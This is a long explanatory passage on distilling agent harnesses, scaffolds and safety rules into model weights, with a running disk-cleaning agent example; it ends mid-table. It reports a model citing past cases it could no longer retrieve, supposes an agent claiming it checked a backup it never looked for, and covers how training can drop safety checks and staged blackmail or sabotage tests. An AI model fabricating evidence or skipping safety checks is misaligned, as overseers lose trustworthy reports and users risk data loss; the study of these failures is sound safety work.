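Training in a harness can also teach a model to rely on it. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained for this reliance because they assumed the harness would stay. Their harness lists the available actions, tracks where the agent has been and what it is holding, and warns the agent when it gets stuck. At each step, they had a larger teacher model choose an action with and without this information, then trained the student to prefer the choice made with it.

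Training raised the student's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation from 9.7% to 63.4% with the harness and from 3.0% to 40.3% without it, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 23. Hiding only the warnings reduced the trained student's success rate to 56.0%, whereas hiding the information about its situation reduced it to 37.3%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the student had partly absorbed the response to warnings but still relied on the harness for information about its situation. However, the warnings appeared on fewer steps, so hiding them removed less. Training with multiple harnesses doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Le and colleagues still found substantial dependence on the harness afterwards.

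A model may also still appear to check its answers after losing access to the evidence it checked them against. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used a harness that drafted an answer to a classification question and then verified it against similar past cases retrieved from a database. They trained the model to reproduce the resulting behaviour without the database. On a test of predicting criminal charges, the model's score rose from 55.3 to 69.5, while the original model scored 60.2 with the harness. Putting the harness back lowered the trained model's score slightly, to 68.4.

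Late in training, the model cited at least one specific past case in 97.5% of sampled answers about criminal charges and 90% of those about chemical reactions, although it could no longer retrieve any. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it had learned the form of the reasoning but not the contents of the database. The model that counted the citations did not check whether the cases existed. The study sampled single answers rather than agent runs, and the reasoning habit evidently helped accuracy. But an agent trained in a similar way might write that it had confirmed a backup without having looked for one. Harness-Zero reduces this risk by requiring each check to appear as a command whose result the student can see.

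### Checks that rarely affect success

Harness-Zero's main results did not include a test of harmful actions. The habit closest to a safety rule is protecting filled cells, which directly helps the agent complete the task, because overwriting an example usually makes the answer wrong. Looking for a backup before deleting a folder usually doesn't help in this way, because in most runs the backup exists and an agent that never looks gets the same result faster.

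The choice of training runs could make this worse. For spreadsheets and apps, Ye and colleagues kept only the runs that completed the task. If a developer did the same with her disk-cleaning agent, she would discard the runs in which the check mattered most, where the agent found no backup, asked for permission and left the disk full because the user refused. She may not need such a strict filter, since a student trained on all the spreadsheet runs scored 43%, compared with 44% for one trained on successes alone. For a safety habit, she could instead keep every run that followed the checklist, whether or not it freed the space.

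## Does withdrawing the scaffold during training help?

In fading, a model trains with written skills or hints that appear less and less often, or only on tasks it fails, and is then tested without them. This is similar to gradually switching off a shield, but with written help. In three studies from 2026, models trained with temporary help had unaided completion rates on household tasks 7 to 9 percentage points higher than models trained without help. Models did not improve in this way when the help was always present or had not been tested first. All of these studies measured task success, not safety.

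### How temporary help creates something to learn from

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts. As in the experiments by Le and colleagues, a group of attempts teaches nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of G independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

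1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When a model succeeds 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. A hint that raises the success rate to 30% increases that share to 94%, but one that raises it to 98% brings the share back down to 15%.

Reward then makes the actions from successful attempts more probable after a prompt that contains the hint. Some of this effect carries over to prompts without the hint, because the same weights produce the responses to both, but the amount is not guaranteed. The content of the hint also matters. A reminder to clean the soap before putting it on the counter leads to actions that the model can repeat unaided, but a hint that reveals where the soap is does not teach the model to search.

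### Three rules for showing help

In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the model help only when they estimate that it will be useful. The model first attempts a task four times alone, then writes four candidate skills, which are short instruction cards based on those attempts. The training program scores each card by how much it would make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. The best card goes into the prompt for four more attempts, but only if its score is positive. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 12% of training tasks received a card.

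*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of help to how well the model does at each type of task. On household tasks, a second model added notes while the average success rate was below 30%, mostly rewrote them between 30% and 85%, and deleted or merged them above that. One note began as an instruction to heat an object before putting it away, became a reminder to make sure it was properly heated, and was gone by the end of training.

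*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to decide what help the student model gets. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads the student's attempts, diagnoses what is going wrong in each type of task, and writes or revises a strategy. The program tests each new strategy on tasks kept out of training, against both the current strategy and no strategy. A strategy appears in at most half of the groups for its task type, so the student keeps practising without help. In one run, GPT-5.5 cut help to almost nothing midway and later increased it again for tasks involving two objects.

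All three methods reward the model for completing the task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed without help on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Test conditions differ between rows, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Trained with temporary help | Trained without help |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScaffold, Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| PATS, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.7 | 73.6 |
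| AutoScaffold, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.9 | 86.7 |

The PATS comparison is the cleanest because both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and Shi and colleagues trained each one three times. They also report a 12.9-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that baseline was trained without the initial fine-tuning.

AutoScaffold's baseline is a figure published by another team, and the two averages were calculated differently. AutoScaffold's 93.9 is a plain average over six task types. The baseline's plain average is 84.6, so the lead on the same measure is about 9 points. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues took the student at several stages of training and trained three copies from each stage for 20 more steps, one with the revised strategies, one with the previous strategies and one with none. The copy with the revised strategies did best every time. Gains were smaller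 in other fields, at 4.0 points on questions that require searching and 1.4 points on mathematics.

The retention ratio isn't useful here because its denominator is close to zero. A library of 55 written skills raised the PATS starting model's success rate only from 7.4% to 10.2%, while training raised it to about 80%. The written help is a way to find successful behaviour, and it can have very little immediate effect on the untrained model.

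### When help is constant or untested

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of AutoScaffold at a time and tested the resulting students on ALFWorld without help.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9 |
| No help | 86.7 |
| Strategies in every prompt | 86.0 |
| Strategies used without testing them first | 79.8 |
| A fixed set of skills from an earlier project | 78.6 |

The paper concludes that constant help is worse than none. But the difference is only 0.7 points, and it would reverse if the baseline used the plain average of 84.6. A safer conclusion is that constant help gained little or nothing. Untested and fixed help did worse than no help with either baseline. An untested strategy can mislead the student on a whole type of task for ten training steps before GPT-5.5 can correct it.

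SkillScaffold also found little benefit from constant help in its ablations. When the program always showed the best card, even one with a negative score, success on ALFWorld was 85.8%, about the same as with no help. Another ablation complicates the case for fading, because the model still reached 90.3% when it learned to write skill cards but never saw them while acting. This gave about half of the method's gain over ordinary training. Writing the instructions and carrying them out use the same weights, so practice at one may improve the other. Showing the cards during attempts accounts for at most the other half of the gain.

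Constant help can also leave a model dependent on it. Shi and colleagues reran SkillRL, a method that keeps its skills in the prompt permanently. Removing the skills at test time lowered ALFWorld success from 71.9% to 47.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 91.4% to 84.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Withdrawing help on a fixed schedule does not reliably solve the problem. SKILL0, which removes skills in planned stages, scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with the larger model (78.1% against 71.7%) but lower with the smaller one (57.6% against 67.9%).

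It is less clear why too much help does damage. Shi and colleagues argue that comprehensive instructions make attempts too uniform to learn from. When they started training with the 55-skill library in place, the final model scored 70.2% unaided, compared with 80.7% when training started with no notes. But when they replayed tasks at five stages of training, the library produced more variation in reward than PATS's own notes at every stage. So lack of variation can't be the whole explanation, at least over the stages they tested. Dependence on the library and chance may both play a part, since results with the library varied widely between training runs.

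### Tasks chosen because help worked there

Zhong and colleagues also tried to show directly that skills had moved into the weights. Early in training, they listed the training tasks on which showing the model a skill had helped. Later they tested the model on those tasks without skills and compared its success rate with its early unaided rate. The first column of figures below gives the rise in points. For comparison, the next gives the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning and the last gives SkillScaffold's lead over that method, both measured on the separate test tasks.

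| Benchmark | Rise on selected tasks | Gain from ordinary training | SkillScaffold's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 19.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 65.0 | 56.9 | 4.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 16.6 | 14.1 | 3.4 |

The choice of tasks probably inflates the rises, as it may have done for Harness-Zero's recovered habits. With only a few attempts per task, some tasks will be on the list because the model happened to fail them when working alone. Measuring the early success rate again with new attempts, once the list was final, would remove this effect, but Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they did.

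A bigger problem is that a model gets better at most tasks during training, and those it fails early on leave plenty of room for improvement, with or without skills. Ordinary training without skills raised ScienceWorld scores by 57 points, so a 65-point rise on selected tasks can't be credited to the skills. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different tasks and starting points. Testing a model trained without skills on the same selected tasks would show how much the skills add, but the study reports no such test. Until someone runs it, the leads of 3 to 9 points on the test tasks are the better estimate of what the method adds.

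### How probable are guided answers without the guidance?

Shi and colleagues tested whether training with skills in the prompt left a trace in the model's probabilities. In an experiment separate from the main PATS runs, they trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with a fixed set of skills in the prompt and one without. They then took 24 successful runs that the original model had produced with the skills and calculated the probability each trained copy assigned to that text without the skills in the prompt.

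The copy trained with skills gave each token a geometric average probability of about 54.8%, compared with 53.0% for the copy trained without them. On new tasks, the first copy succeeded 34.4% of the time with the skills and 23.0% without them, while the second succeeded 17.7% of the time. The first copy's advantage was therefore about 17 points with the skills and 5 without them. Even the 5-point advantage is uncertain, because each copy had only five training runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. The 24 runs also came from only two game files, 16 of them from one. The method would be useful for safety, because a developer could calculate the probability her trained agent assigns to a careful run without letting the agent delete anything.

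### Deleting the skill from recorded runs

Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, removed the help from the training data before training. They started with 3.35 million recorded agent runs by real users, of which only 3.2% loaded a skill and then acted. From a selection of the successful ones, they deleted the call that loaded the skill, the document it returned and any remarks about it, but kept the actions that followed. They then fine-tuned models to imitate the edited runs, without using a reward or withdrawing the help gradually.

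In the test, a model continued a recorded run from just before the original agent loaded a skill. It had up to three turns, and the program returned recorded results for its tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each continuation with one by the original model and scored both from 1 to 5. The figures are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training runs | Preferred to the original | Change in mark | Still asks for the missing skill |
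|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 16.7% |
| Skill calls left in | 58.9% | +0.42 | 44.5% |
| Skill calls deleted | 82.8% | +1.23 | 2.6% |
| Deleted, plus some runs left intact | 75.9% | +1.00 | 19.5% |

Liu and colleagues report headline improvements of 54.4% for this model and 24.8% for a 72-billion-parameter one, both from training only on edited runs. The percentages are rises in the average mark, which went from about 2.3 to 3.5 for the smaller model. They recommend the mixture in the last row, which gave 42.8% and 7.3%, because the models trained only on edited runs stopped loading skills they still needed. On tasks that depended on private or specialised information, the smaller model loaded a skill 13% of the time, down from 50% before training. A disk-cleaning agent trained only on edited runs might no longer open a company's list of protected folders.

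Training on runs with the skill calls deleted clearly worked better than training on runs that kept them, although a model that asks for the missing skill wastes one of its three turns. The study did not train a comparison model on equally good runs that never involved a skill. That control matters because the fine-tuned model did just as well on skills absent from its training data, winning 82.2% of those comparisons. It may have learned general good working habits, or a style that the judge prefers. The marks also do not measure whether tasks were completed, since no tool calls were carried out.

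### The Scaffolding Brittleness Index

In *Generative World Models of Tasks*, a proposal for training robot footballers, Hill (2025) suggests a Scaffolding Brittleness Index to measure whether an agent has learned the strategy in its scaffold or still depends on the scaffold. The index would compare the final performance of three agents: one trained with the full scaffold, one with part of it removed, and one with a deliberately wrong scaffold. Small differences would suggest that the agent had learned the strategy. Hill gives no formula for combining the three scores and reports no experiments.

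Nobody appears to have measured the index. AutoScaffold's ablations come close, with scores of 86.0% for constant help, 93.9% for varying help and 79.8% for untested help, a rough stand-in for a wrong scaffold. The index treats fading as a possible source of loss, which doesn't fit these results, since varying help scored highest. The index also lacks an agent trained with no scaffold, so if all three agents scored the same, the reason might be that the scaffold never mattered. *Generative World Models of Tasks* also doesn't specify that the final tests take place without the scaffold. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a test closer to what a developer needs, which runs one finished system with its full scaffold, with an impaired one and with none, but illustrates it only with made-up data.

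### Why a safety checklist would fade too soon

A developer who applied these methods to her disk-cleaning agent could easily train it to be careless, because checking for a backup rarely changes whether a run succeeds. If 19 of every 20 folders have a backup, comparing attempts on those 19 won't teach the agent to check for one.

The rules for withdrawing help would make this worse. An agent that never looks for a backup still succeeds 95% of the time, so PATS would start deleting notes, quite possibly including the one about backups. SkillScaffold would score a card by its effect on the probability of the agent's earlier attempts. If all four attempts had succeeded without a check, a card that told the agent to check would make those attempts less probable, so it would get a negative score and never appear. AutoScaffold's instructions tell GPT-5.5 to begin withdrawing a strategy once unaided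 success passes 50%. All three methods treat help as unnecessary when the agent completes the task without it, but a safety check is meant for the rare run that seems to be going well but isn't.

A safety version of this training would therefore have to make the reward depend on checking. The developer could subtract reward for every deletion without a check, whether or not a backup existed, or have the agent practise on disposable disks where half the backups are missing. She should base the withdrawal of the checklist on how often the agent skips checks without it, not on how often it frees the space. Imitation avoids part of the problem, since SkillCore's training copies a recorded check even if the check didn't affect the result. However, its filter favours completed runs, as Harness-Zero's did, so it might discard runs in which the agent rightly stopped.

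In the final test, the developer would count the agent's unsafe deletions without the checklist, in situations chosen without regard to whether the checklist had worked there. She would also need to test another copy of the agent, trained with the same penalties but never shown the checklist. Without that copy, she couldn't tell whether any improvement in safety came from fading the checklist or from the penalties alone.

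## What can a model not take over from its scaffold?

Harness-Zero's student kept, on average, the benefit of its harness after the harness was removed. In other experiments, on puzzles and mathematics, students the same size as the original model did not keep the benefit. Some scaffolds carry out computations that are too long for a model to complete in the steps it has on its own. Others supply current facts that a model's weights can't contain, such as whether a backup exists today. A theorem and tests of skill support the computational limit, but none of those tests measured safety.

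### Brackets and boxes

For *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, each with two layers and about 680,000 weights. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, closing them in the right order. The other, Sokoban, was to plan how to push a box onto a target in a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar version that resembled the training data and an unfamiliar one, with different frequencies of bracket types in the first task and longer solutions in Sokoban.

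Gai and colleagues then put the model inside search harnesses. In the backtracking harness, the model proposes a step and a verifier estimates the chance that the model will still reach a valid solution. If the step lowers that chance from V to V′, the harness takes it back with probability 1 − V′/V. For example, it has a 75% chance of taking back a step that lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.2. Another harness ran A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of positions and always continues from the one that looks likely to lead to the shortest solution. The model only had to pick the two most promising moves at each position. With A*, it solved 99% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

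Student models of the same size then trained on written records of these searches. Those that started from the original model ended up about as good as it was, well below the harness, and those trained from scratch did worse than the original. Gai and colleagues varied the format and number of records (1,000 to 20,000), the length of training and the share of ordinary solutions mixed in, but none of these changes closed the gap.

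The backtracking tests were somewhat unfair because the student had to work without the verifier. One version of the verifier scored a position by having the original model complete the solution 1,000 times. Part of the gap therefore comes from losing the verifier's information and computation, which training on the records could not restore.

### From single edges to whole paths

Gai and colleagues argue that a student of this size can't represent the harness's search. Their theorem is about reachability, which means whether any path leads from a given start to a given target in a network of nodes joined by one-way edges. Inside the harness, the model only answers questions such as "is there an edge from A to B?", each of which takes a single table lookup.

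Suppose a graph has five nodes with the edges A→B, A→C, C→D and D→E, and the task is to decide whether there is a path from A to E. In each round, the harness queries edges from the nodes it has just found to those it hasn't reached.

| Round | Searching from | Questions asked | Nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | B, C |
| 2 | B and C | 4 | D |
| 3 | D | 1 | E |

The search reaches its answer after nine easy questions. Without the edge C→D, the second round would find nothing and the search would end with "no" after eight questions. For N nodes, the search needs at most N² questions, and the harness only has to store which nodes it has reached and its current place in the search.

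A student without the harness receives the whole table of edges and has to give the answer itself. Each layer of a transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed, so the number of consecutive stages can't grow with the network those edges describe. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a model can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of stages.

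Reachability is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Any such machine can be drawn as a network, with its possible states as nodes and its legal steps as edges. The machine accepts an input exactly when a path leads from its starting state to an accepting one. If a student could solve reachability on every network, all of NL would therefore be inside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but no one has proved it.

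Written reasoning that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length achieves nothing that a fixed number of stages couldn't. There are few enough possible texts for a circuit to check all of them at once. With two symbols and ten positions, for instance, there are 1,024. For each text, the circuit checks whether the model would have written it and whether it leads to "yes", which adds only two stages. Sampling many short answers and taking a vote doesn't replace one long chain of reasoning either, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025), which relies on a similar conjecture.

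### What the theorem leaves open

Conjectures about complexity can be proved or refuted. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. A month earlier, the two companies' models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundational assumption since 1999, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). If NL did lie inside TC⁰, the theorem would rule nothing out, though training might still fail to find the solution.

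In practice, it matters more that the theorem covers networks of every size. A transformer can handle small ones by doubling the length of the paths it has found at each stage. In the example, the first stage joins A→C to C→D to get a path from A to D. The next joins that path to D→E to get a path from A to E. Two doublings are enough for any path of up to four edges, the longest that five nodes can require, and ten are enough for a thousand nodes.

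*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) turns this method into a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes. A model with 32 layers could handle any network of up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers could handle up to about 2.1 billion nodes. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the larger figure has no practical meaning.

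The limit can be abrupt in a trained model. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that applies the same layer repeatedly and moves information along one edge each time. It needs four passes to carry information across five nodes in a row, and its accuracy drops to chance if it gets only three.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a model that searches by writing out its reasoning at length. In the example, a model could write A, B, A, C, D, E, returning to A after the dead end at B. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can search any network this way, in a number of steps proportional to the nodes plus the edges. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that such a model can also learn the procedure from suitable examples and apply it to networks it has never seen, although its first layer is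 fixed in advance. In the experiments of *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), trained transformers that wrote out enough steps answered perfectly on networks of 5 to 35 nodes.

These results make it doubtful that the theorem explains the puzzle experiments. The theorem shows that some harnesses do work that no model of a certain kind can take over once the problem is large enough. But the students in the experiments wrote out whole searches, so they weren't restricted to short reasoning, and the boards were no larger than five by five. The students may have failed because the search was hard to learn.

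### Larger students, simpler scaffolds, longer reasoning

Gai and colleagues trained students of up to several million weights on the same records. The largest student outperformed the backtracking harness. No student matched the A* harness, though the gap shrank from 65 points to 13. A limit on what small models can represent could explain these gains, but so could the fact that larger networks are often easier to train.

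They also tried a simpler scaffold on the bracket strings. When a verifier flagged the latest bracket as a mistake, the harness deleted the last four brackets and let the model rewrite them. The student learned to request these deletions itself. The table gives the retention and the percentage of valid strings for a student whose training included some unfamiliar strings.

| Strings | Original model | With scaffold and perfect verifier | Student | Retention |
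|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.7 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 0.47 |
| Unfamiliar | 65.0 | 87.3 | 67.7 | 0.12 |

Gai and colleagues say that the student recovers the scaffold's accuracy on familiar strings. But the original model had less than five points to gain there, and on unfamiliar strings the student gained almost nothing. The student also still relied on a program to carry out the deletions it specified. This is weak evidence that a model can absorb a simpler scaffold without growing.

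The test of longer reasoning used arithmetic problems that take 20 steps. Each model learned to write the first L steps and then the answer. With a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept a correct one, accuracy was high for every L. Without the scaffold, accuracy was poor for small L, rose sharply between L = 18 and L = 19, and then matched the accuracy with the scaffold. None of these models trained on the scaffold's runs, so the test shows that written steps can replace a scaffold, but not whether a model can absorb one through training.

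Some long procedures don't need written steps. To find out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, a person might go through it item by item. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a version of this task with written steps and then, as training gradually removes them, learn to give the answer at once. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result in which each layer combines pairs of results from the layer before, so eight items take three layers. This is possible because the work can be done in parallel. The number of steps in a written procedure is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn to carry it out without writing them down.

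### One run against 85 calls

Gai and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. Their harness, Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. In each call at the bottom, the model attempts the problem separately. In each call above, it reads several attempts and writes a new solution. With four branches at each of three levels, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

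The model solved about 31% of 500 test problems alone and 43.6% with the harness's 85 calls. Students trained to write out a whole tree in a single run levelled off near 36%, so they retained roughly 0.4 of the harness's gain. They recovered most of the benefit of small trees, but their accuracy collapsed when the trees were three levels deep. Giving the 1.7-billion-weight student more adjustable weights during training added only 2.2 points, whereas a student with 4 billion weights scored higher than the harness. But the larger model was probably already better at mathematics, and measuring how much it learned from the trees would require comparing it with the same model before training.

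A harness's record is sometimes too long for a model to learn from. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built to write proofs, did not measurably improve with trees of five to seven calls. A tree of 40 calls helped, but its full record would be about 1.4 million tokens, over five times what the model can read at once.

### Why Harness-Zero's student did better

Harness-Zero's student was no larger than the model that had used the harness, so size doesn't explain its success. Its procedure was easier to learn because the routines in its spreadsheet and app harnesses were short and the model could already perform every step. The chemistry harness was the closest to a search and had the lowest retention. The trained student checked its molecules with a chemistry program in all 60 tasks selected for that habit, but it listed several candidates before choosing one in only 59 of 88 tasks.

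The student also had more steps. Its training runs averaged about 19 turns for apps, six for spreadsheets and four for chemistry. It could reason before each action and saw the result of every command before choosing the next, whereas the mathematics student had to write dozens of attempts and syntheses in one go without outside feedback.

Most importantly, the agent kept a command line. It could write a short program to search the five-node network, then read the answer, and the same program would work for a million nodes. Training then only has to teach the model when to write the program. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because part of the computation happens outside the transformer.

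The training method may also explain some of the difference. Gai and colleagues' students copied complete records, and Harness-Zero's own student learned little when it copied complete runs. Neither study tried Harness-Zero's step-by-step corrections on the bracket or Sokoban tasks. Doing so would show how much of the gap comes from copying.

### A checklist line that hides a search

Most items on the disk-cleaning checklist require little computation. Listing a folder, looking for its backup and asking the user take about three actions, no matter how many files are on the disk. If a model doesn't learn these habits in training, its size is probably not the reason.

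The instruction "Make sure nothing else needs this folder" is just as short, but it can require a long search. Suppose the developer's invoicing program reads a settings file, which names a template stored in "old_builds". Deleting the folder would then break the invoices. Finding out whether such a chain of references exists is the reachability problem, with files as nodes. A model that judges the folder safe without searching will miss some chains, however well it has been trained. To find them all, it has to follow the references one by one or run a program that does.

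Training can teach an agent to start such a search, but teaching it to finish may be harder. Of the 28 habits that Ye and colleagues tracked, Harness-Zero's student was worst at fetching results page by page until none remained. It did this in 21 of 53 tasks. Such a loop is easy to compute, so the weakness lies in the habit. An agent that read only the first page of references could easily report, wrongly, that nothing uses a folder. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving the search in a small tool that returns every reference and training the agent to call it.

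### Facts, reviewers and blocks

Some parts of a scaffold would have to stay outside the model, however large it was. A model's weights are fixed before a run begins, so they can't record that the backup drive failed this morning or that the user has just refused permission. Training can teach an agent to check the drive and ask the user, but the answers have to come from outside the model.

The harness also controls what the model can see. Ye and colleagues say that some of this work is hard to express as responses for a student model to imitate, and that their method reduces what a harness must provide but doesn't remove the need for one. A model can learn to keep notes in a file, but if the harness deletes an instruction from the context, the model can't follow that instruction unless something restores it.

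Independent review is valuable because the reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each overlook 10% of dangerous deletions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if they overlook the same deletions, 10% do.

Having the agent review itself instead can do harm. Ye and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B review its own steps in the chemistry task, without training it. Its success rate fell from 16% to 12%, though a difference that small could be chance. With guidance from the specialised harness, it reached 36%, compared with 48% when ordinary code applied the harness. The reviewer replaced two thirds of the steps, and on balance its changes made things worse.

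A hard block can't move into the weights because a language model gives every next token some probability above zero. Training can make a forbidden deletion extremely unlikely, but only a program that inspects commands can block one no matter what the model writes. This is also one reason to leave shields on after training. The hook on the developer's laptop also keeps working when she switches to a new model, whereas she would have to train and measure the habit again.

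## Can a model be trained to follow safety rules it no longer sees?

Developers can train a model to follow safety rules that no longer appear in its prompt. In a 2026 comparison, three chat models trained on a written policy resisted harmful requests better without the policy in the prompt than the original models did with it. Most of this evidence comes from single questions put to chatbots. The evidence on agents with tools comes mainly from staged dilemmas about matters such as blackmail and sabotage. Training greatly reduced misconduct in those tests, but the tests don't cover routine precautions such as checking for a backup.

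### Answering with the rules, training without them

In 2021, Anthropic's researchers made their language models better assistants by putting a long prompt in front of every question. It contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt used up space in the model's context, so *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though the prompt were still there. Training minimises

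L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model being trained. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt to read. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model that reads it predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but it doesn't make the model predict 64 at the start of a new text.

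Context distillation lowered the toxicity of the largest models' text about as much as the prompt did. People comparing chat replies preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation seems to have lost a little of the benefit.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to task instructions, so their results concern skill rather than safety. They had a model answer with a task description and four examples, then trained it to give the same answers from the input alone. Its average score on ten language tasks rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 when it could read the instructions. It therefore retained about 0.75 of the gain from reading them, though the starting score was low partly because the untrained model could not tell which task to do.

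Another experiment by Snell and colleagues is relevant to revising a safety policy. They taught a model to link numbered labels to four tasks, then shuffled the labels and trained it again. When each label appeared only with inputs typical of its own task, the model scored 68% with the right label and 61% with a wrong one, because it had mostly learned to recognise the inputs and ignore the label. When each label appeared with a mix of inputs, the model scored 70% with the right label and 16% with a wrong one. Training a model to follow a safety rule could fail in the same way if the training runs showed careful behaviour only with folders that looked important.

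OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) extended the idea to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A model receives a request with OpenAI's safety rules, reasons about which rules apply, and answers. Developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer. According to BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, a judge model later scores answers against the rules during reinforcement learning. The trained model can therefore recall the rules and apply them to a new request. OpenAI used this method on its o-series models.

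### Scoring an answer token by token

Fine-tuning on answers written with the rules in view has the usual weakness of imitation. On-policy self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also has the rules. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, describe the method for mathematics, with a loss of this form:

L(θ) = E_{y ~ p_θ(· | x)} [ (1/T) Σ_t D( p_θ₀(· | c, x, y_<t), p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

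Here x is the request, y is the student's answer of T tokens, y_<t is the part of y before token t, and c is the text given only to the teacher. The teacher keeps the starting weights θ₀ while training changes the student's weights θ. D is a measure of divergence, and the average is over the student's own answers.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has just found "old_builds" and is about to write a command. The probabilities below are invented.

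| Next token | Student without the checklist | Teacher with the checklist | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm (delete) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ls (list the contents) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The divergence of the student from the teacher at this token is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.61

After some training it falls to about 0.24. The student gets this correction whether or not the folder had a backup, which avoids the problem with rewards that depend only on the outcome.

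Some methods use the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions and here starts at about 0.78. The choice matters when the teacher favours several good actions. If the teacher is equally likely to list the files or ask the user, the reverse divergence penalises a student that always lists the files fairly lightly, while the forward divergence penalises it heavily because it never asks. Training with the reverse divergence can therefore narrow the range of actions a model takes.

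Giving the teacher more information doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues trained students on competition mathematics with teachers that saw either a full solution or a brief hint. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 64.8 when the teacher's hint was a short framing of the problem, and 63.4 when the teacher saw the full solution. An 8-billion-parameter student also did slightly better with a hint, while the smallest student did best with the full solution. At every size, the full solution changed the teacher's probabilities the most. A long safety policy may likewise change a teacher's wording a lot without helping it teach better.

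### Finding rules that change the answer

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. The teacher's prompt encourages it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They chose the refusal prompt by comparing 30 candidates on teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the original model answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it.

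The flip rate is close to the scaffold benefit in the retention formula. In the invented disk example, the checklist lowers the rate of bad deletions from 30% to 5%, so it must flip between 25% and 30% of runs, depending on whether the remaining bad runs also went wrong without it. A developer can measure the flip rate before training anything.

Prompts with higher flip rates led to less harmful students in all three models tested. But the check used only three prompts, and for any one model, three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Flip rate is a sensible measure, though this is weak evidence that it predicts the outcome of training.

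Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which works like context distillation. In ThinkSafe, the model writes refusals while it can see an instruction, a filter keeps the safe ones, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce them without the instruction. Both methods used requests from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered harmfully, averaged over three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless requests it refused, averaged over two.

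| Model | Harmful answers: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless requests refused: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
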